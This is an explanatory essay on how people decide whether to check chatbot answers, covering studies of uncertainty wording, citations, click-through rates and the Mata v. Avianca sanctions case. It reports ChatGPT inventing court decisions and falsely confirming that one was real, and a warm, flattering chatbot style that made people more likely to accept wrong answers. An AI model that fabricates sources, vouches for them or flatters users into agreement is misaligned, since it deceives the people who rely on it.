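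People who saw doubt expressed in the first person also reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the doubtful answers, compared with 23 per cent of the other answers, but they did not click significantly more of the AI's links. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, people opened the source 70 per cent of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30 per cent of the time when it didn't.

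Companies may hesitate to let their systems express doubt in the first person. People who saw such doubt answered more questions correctly than those who saw none, but were less keen to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

### Citations

Citations are the most obvious feature a chatbot can borrow from a reference work. They let people verify an answer, but they can also reassure people who never look at them. Li and Aral found that adding links to AI answers raised trust just as much when some of the links were broken, irrelevant or invented as when all of them were valid.

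That comparison was a fairly weak test. The researchers replaced just one link with a bad one in each of seven of the nine answers. They left the other two unchanged because Google's original references were already wrong, so people in the "valid" condition also saw some bad links.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a live chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person's answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages taken at random from the results for other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

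Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, though less than relevant ones do. They estimate that a relevant citation raised trust by about 0.39 points and a random one by about 0.13. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Relevance may also have mattered little because few people could judge it. The citations appeared as numbers, and people could see the web address only by moving the mouse over them. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10 per cent. For the rest, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The few people who looked would have had to cut their ratings by more than 2.6 points to lower the overall average by 0.26. They gave the answers with random citations an average of 7.6, only about half a point below the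 average for all answers with citations. Much of the 0.26-point difference may therefore have come from chance differences between the groups.

People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have looked because they already had doubts. Those who came across a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, although a lawyer or librarian would probably take an irrelevant source as a serious warning.

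Citations that show how a system reached a claim can make people more critical. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this with a chatbot that analyses data. People rated its incorrect statements as less accurate when they came with citations than with computer code or no explanation. The citations also seem to have made errors more noticeable, which may have lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's overall reliability.

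## When people check answers: interviews, observed use and court cases

In everyday use, people ask their own questions and decide whether an answer needs checking. Some researchers have recorded which pages people open after getting an AI's answer, and others have asked people why they check or don't. In one court case, a judge questioned a lawyer under oath about what he had checked.

### A chatbot with a search engine beside it

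Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. Each question had only one wrong answer that the chatbot could give. For example, when asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants.

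The answers included working links to sources. A button below each answer opened a page of Google results without an AI summary, and people could also ask the chatbot more questions or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

On each of the six questions, 62 to 64 per cent of people opened at least one page.

| What people did at least once | Share of people |
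|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary web page | 68% |
| Opened another AI source, such as a different chatbot | 41% |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 40% |
| None of these | 13% |

Most people were consistent. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none, while only 54 did so for some. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked people afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, for example when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have varied how thoroughly they checked, but people seem to describe a habit as if they had decided each time whether to check.

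People checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. Because answers were randomly assigned to be right or wrong, this is good evidence that people could not tell which ones needed checking. The warmth of the chatbot's style did not significantly affect checking either.

Trust in chatbots was a much better predictor. In the researchers' model, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 93 per cent lower odds of opening an ordinary web page. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to message this one, so some of them were asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer.

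The researchers call this prior trust, but they measured it after the six questions. Suppose two people start with the same opinion of chatbots. One checks every answer, finds three errors and reports low trust, while the other checks nothing, finds no errors and reports high trust. Low trust would then appear to have caused the checking, when it was actually a result of it. The finding that people checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot has the same problem, because they rated the difficulty after answering.

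### What warmth and web searches did

About half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, a friendly manner makes people more likely to side with the chatbot without noticing its influence.

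Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. It did not significantly reduce how many questions people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had two other wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose a wrong one.

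People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This may not hold for other questions, because the researchers had picked ones that confuse search engines as well as chatbots. One asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela higher. In the model of when a check is worthwhile, such questions have a low *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. For a question about a library's opening hours, *d* would probably be higher.

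People who tended to use other AI sources were more accurate than those who didn't. But a given person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. Perhaps people who consult several chatbots are better at this kind of task.

In a small study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025), 15 participants judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results alongside. Of the 30 answers, 28 were right.

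| | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

With the search results, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, although the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. Overall, they made 1.6 more correct judgements and spent almost 22 minutes longer, or about 13 minutes for each extra correct judgement. Some of the improvement may have come from judging the same answers a second time. People who clicked more links accepted fewer wrong answers, so reading the linked pages may be a better check than glancing at the results.

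People probably checked more in the experiment with 199 participants than they would at home. The search button was in front of them, they knew the browser extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

### What prompts people to check

In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people said they checked a chatbot's answer mainly when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, people who asked about legal rights confirmed the answers with government websites or law firms. The interviewees were in the United States and India, used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They shared their screens while using a chatbot and went through some of their earlier conversations.

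Both reasons fit the model of checking, because a surprising answer raises *p*, the expected error rate, and a serious matter raises *L*, the loss from an error. But people can rely on surprise only if they already know something about the subject. One person noticed that a chatbot had given last year's American football fixtures, and CNTI points out that the people who caught such mistakes were already well informed. Someone new to football would have had no reason to check.

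A wrong answer is even harder to catch when it matches what the person already believes. If a parent wrongly thinks a child can take an adult's dose of paracetamol and a chatbot gives the same answer, the parent will find nothing suspicious in it. If the parent also thinks the question is routine, the parent has neither reason to check.

CNTI's interviewees often treated links as proof of accuracy without opening them. One felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Another called chatbots "nothing but a library" that collects information people have stored. This person clearly took chatbots for reference works, which suggests why they might not suspect one of inventing a fact. But the interviews cannot show that the comparison came first. The person may have stopped checking because it was tedious, and only later found a comparison that made this seem reasonable.

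When people checked, they most often compared answers from two chatbots. This is a weaker check if both systems were trained on the same mistaken websites, just as two encyclopaedias could contain the same wrong date of birth taken from one source.

People can also choose a different tool instead of checking an answer. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people look up health questions in 2024 with Google, ChatGPT and Alexa. Which tool people preferred depended partly on how serious the question was. Some doubted ChatGPT's accuracy but still found it useful for summarising a complicated subject or suggesting search terms, where an error would do less harm. Many skipped Google's AI summary and went straight to the ordinary results. The participants may have been more careful than usual because the researchers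 had asked them to explain what they trusted and why.

### Keeping a system that makes mistakes

People can know that a system is unreliable and still use it every day. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Many felt that AI made them more capable, and these users did not use it noticeably less after it made mistakes.

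A business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot, which she felt had helped her in much more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student called Sal found that a chatbot had invented a figure in some investment advice. He said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable".

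One failure did not persuade either of them that the machine was broken, contrary to what the perfect automation schema predicts. Sal expected a high error rate and apparently tolerated a high one too. Rhonda seems to have judged the chatbot by everything it had done for her, including benefits that an error rate does not measure, and to have compared a bad presentation with years of feeling stuck, not just with a good presentation.

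The category people put a chatbot in may also matter, although its effect can't be separated from that of the benefits in the interviews. Another participant, Angela, described her chatbot as her "personal trainer", "nutritionist" and "advisor", all roles in which people expect some mistakes. In CNTI's interviews, people were also more patient with chatbots than with news articles. They gently corrected a chatbot and asked it to try again, which they couldn't do with a printed page.

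Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so they did not hear from anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. The gains were also the participants' own impressions. Without a chatbot, Rhonda might still have left the cult, and Sal might have made better investments. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI systems, though the study also reports many criticisms from participants, including the fear that relying on AI was making them less intelligent.

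People can keep using a system without relying on its answers. Dagmar, a lawyer in the study, used chatbots for translation in her practice even though she found their wrong results very believable. She could have been checking every sentence or none. People who say that errors don't put them off may have learned to work around them.

### How often people open cited sources

People can overstate how much they check, and usage records avoid this problem. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of these visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with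 a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

The 1 per cent figure may be slightly low, because the analysis included only the first three sources in each summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors on Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rate, explains that a desktop page highlighted at most three sources unless the user asked to see more. The analysis also covered only where people went next, so it missed anyone who did another search first and came back to the source later.

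*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went from ChatGPT to another website in 5.4 per cent of sessions, whereas 31.1 per cent of Google searches led to one. Over the ten months, about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT users are less careful. Google's ordinary results are mostly links that people have to open to get an answer, whereas many ChatGPT sessions have no sources because the chatbot hasn't searched the web. Some requests, such as help with a birthday poem, also give users nothing to verify.

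| Records or survey | What the percentage is a share of | Opened a source |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions, including those without a web search | 5.4% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Ordinary web pages opened during the experiment | 1% came from the chatbot's links |
| Reuters Institute | All survey respondents, including people who don't get news from chatbots | 4% say always or often |

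The survey in the last row comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) and covers 27 countries and territories. Only 9 per cent of respondents got news from chatbots. Of those, 42 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The 4 per cent figure is therefore low mainly because few people use chatbots for news.

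Still, 42 per cent is surprisingly high compared with the browsing records. People interested enough in news to ask a chatbot about it may actually open more sources than someone looking up a film star. They may also be more likely to remember the times they clicked than the times they didn't, or give the answer they think a careful reader should give.

People also open sources for reasons other than checking an answer. In the Reuters Institute survey, which let people give more than one reason, 51 per cent of chatbot users who click through to news said they wanted more detail. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent clicked to verify facts and 43 per cent to check the source. Users of search engines and social media gave these last two reasons less often.

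A click can even be a sign of satisfaction. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed records from a research assistant called Asta, where users clicked links in at least 15 per cent of one type of report. The researchers treated clicks as a measure of success because people who clicked were more likely to come back. For another type, the click rate was 5.5 per cent for reports that an AI judge rated as high quality and 3.8 per cent for those it rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly because they were suspicious, the worse reports should have had more clicks.

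People open few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked them only about 12 per cent of the time and hovered over them about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that people treat chatbots as authoritative experts. The students may equally have thought they already knew some of the answers, since one question was why leaves change colour in autumn.

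Changing where the sources appear may not do much to make people check them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people clicked less than once per round to verify something in the full text of a source, whether the interface put sources in a sidebar, a footer, a collapsible list or floating cards. The layout did affect how much they browsed the list of citations.

People who open few sources may still be acting sensibly. If they expect 5 per cent of answers to be wrong and a one-minute check catches four errors in five, then by the earlier formula a check is worthwhile only if an error would be worse for them than losing 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or 25, minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile for a question about a legal deadline but not for most questions about film stars.

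### Mata v. Avianca

A lawyer who failed to check court decisions invented by ChatGPT later said that he had mistaken it for a search engine. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited the invented decisions.

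Steven Schwartz wrote the document, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* describes what followed in 2023.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the document with the invented decisions |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers say that they cannot find most of the cases |
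| 11 and 12 April | The court orders LoDuca to produce nine decisions |
| 25 April | LoDuca files copies or excerpts of eight and says he cannot find the ninth |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that ChatGPT supplied the cases |
| 22 June | The court imposes sanctions |

Schwartz's firm used Fastcase, a legal database that gave it only limited access to federal cases. When he found nothing useful there, he tried ChatGPT for the first time, having heard about it from his family and the press. At the hearing, he said he had "falsely assumed" that it "was like a super search engine".

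He confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He looked for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, an invented decision, and could not find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was. When he wrote the document, he did not have the full text of any decision ChatGPT had supplied, although he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the case.

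Carefully reading even the excerpts would have helped. *Varghese* begins with a claim about a man's death, then becomes a dispute about a different man who missed his flight. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

The court found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had reason to think *Varghese* probably didn't exist, but he avoided confirming this and did not tell the court that he had failed to find it. LoDuca had signed the document without reading any of the cases, and later falsely claimed to be on holiday to get more time. The court ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision.

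Castel did not object to lawyers using AI. The opinion begins by listing other help that good lawyers use, including junior colleagues, legal encyclopaedias and databases, and says that lawyers must still make sure their filings are accurate. Under that rule, Schwartz would have had the same duty to check ChatGPT's answers if it had been a reference work or a junior colleague.

### What the lawyer's explanation can show

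Schwartz's explanation fits the idea of a category error well. He said, "I just never thought it could be made up." A search engine can return an irrelevant or outdated case, but it doesn't usually invent one. Someone who took ChatGPT for a search engine would therefore look out for irrelevant or outdated cases rather than invented ones.

Such a belief can make a failed check seem harmless. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a case is invented, and that a search would fail to find 5 per cent of real cases. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the case is invented rises to

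*0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17 per cent*

which is a good reason to keep looking. But if the lawyer thinks invention is impossible, the chance starts at zero and stays there however many searches fail. Schwartz said he had supposed that *Varghese* might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access.

Still, his testimony is weak evidence of what he believed. He was facing sanctions when he gave it, and an honest misunderstanding was one of the few explanations that could help him. He had also changed his story. He first wrote that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then admitted that it had been his only source apart from the failed search on Fastcase. In one statement he implied that ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese* had reassured him, and in a later one he said that they had confirmed his suspicions.

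The court rejected his claim that in early May he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. By then he had failed to find *Varghese*, read Avianca's complaint and understood that the court couldn't find the cases either. The court did not decide whether he thought ChatGPT was a search engine when he first used it. He could have believed that in February and had serious doubts by April, in which case the belief would explain his original mistake but not his later silence.

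His questions to ChatGPT are better evidence, because he wrote them before he was in trouble. Some, such as "show me more cases", would suit a search engine. But in his first request, he told ChatGPT to "argue" that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the time limit, which is more like an instruction to a junior lawyer. He may have begun by treating ChatGPT as an assistant and then trusted its citations as he would a database's.

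LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and read the document mainly for style and grammar before signing it. His part in the case does not depend on any belief about AI, since he would probably have signed just as readily if Schwartz had invented the cases himself.

### Why warnings may not be enough

Lawyers have continued to file invented citations since the case received wide publicity. A rise in such filings would not prove that lawyers were getting more careless, because many more of them now use AI and courts know what to look for. If AI helped write 10,000 filings one year and 200,000 a few years later, while the share with invented citations fell from 1 to 0.2 per cent, the number of bad filings would still rise from 100 to 400.

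If the main problem was lawyers mistaking chatbots for search engines, publicity should have helped, since the news reports were about exactly this mistake. Some lawyers may have missed the news. Others may believe that the warning applies only to ChatGPT and that a product sold for legal research is really a database. They would still be wrong about what kind of tool they were using, but in a different way from Schwartz.

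The cost of checking seems too small to explain much on its own. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, spending two minutes looking up a citation costs $10. If the penalty is $5,000 and the search catches every invented case, checking is worthwhile when the lawyer expects more than 1 in 500 citations to be invented. If only one in ten invented citations is discovered, the threshold rises to 1 in 50. Reading a case to make sure it supports the argument might take half an hour and cost $150, which raises the threshold for that check to 3 in 100 even if every mistake is discovered. Reading the cases matters because most of the real ones in the Avianca document did not support the points for which Schwartz cited them.

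A lack of time does not explain why Schwartz cited *Varghese* after failing to find it. His firm had already obtained an extra month to reply to Avianca, and he had time to look for the case. Workload could still make lawyers skip even a quick check, and a poor research service, like the one at Schwartz's firm, may add to the problem.

When lawyers who have heard the warnings still make errors, the cause is probably unchecked delegation more than a belief that chatbots cannot invent cases. A lawyer may know that they can, but assume that a colleague has looked up the citations, or that this draft is fine because the last ten were. The daily users who called their chatbots unreliable show that people can believe this without changing what they do.

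Lawyers' statements in court are unlikely to settle the matter. As ignorance of AI becomes a less convincing excuse, a lawyer facing sanctions has more reason to blame a deadline or an assistant, whatever the real cause was. An anonymous survey would help by removing some of that incentive. It would help more if it also asked lawyers who had caught an invented citation in time what made them look it up.
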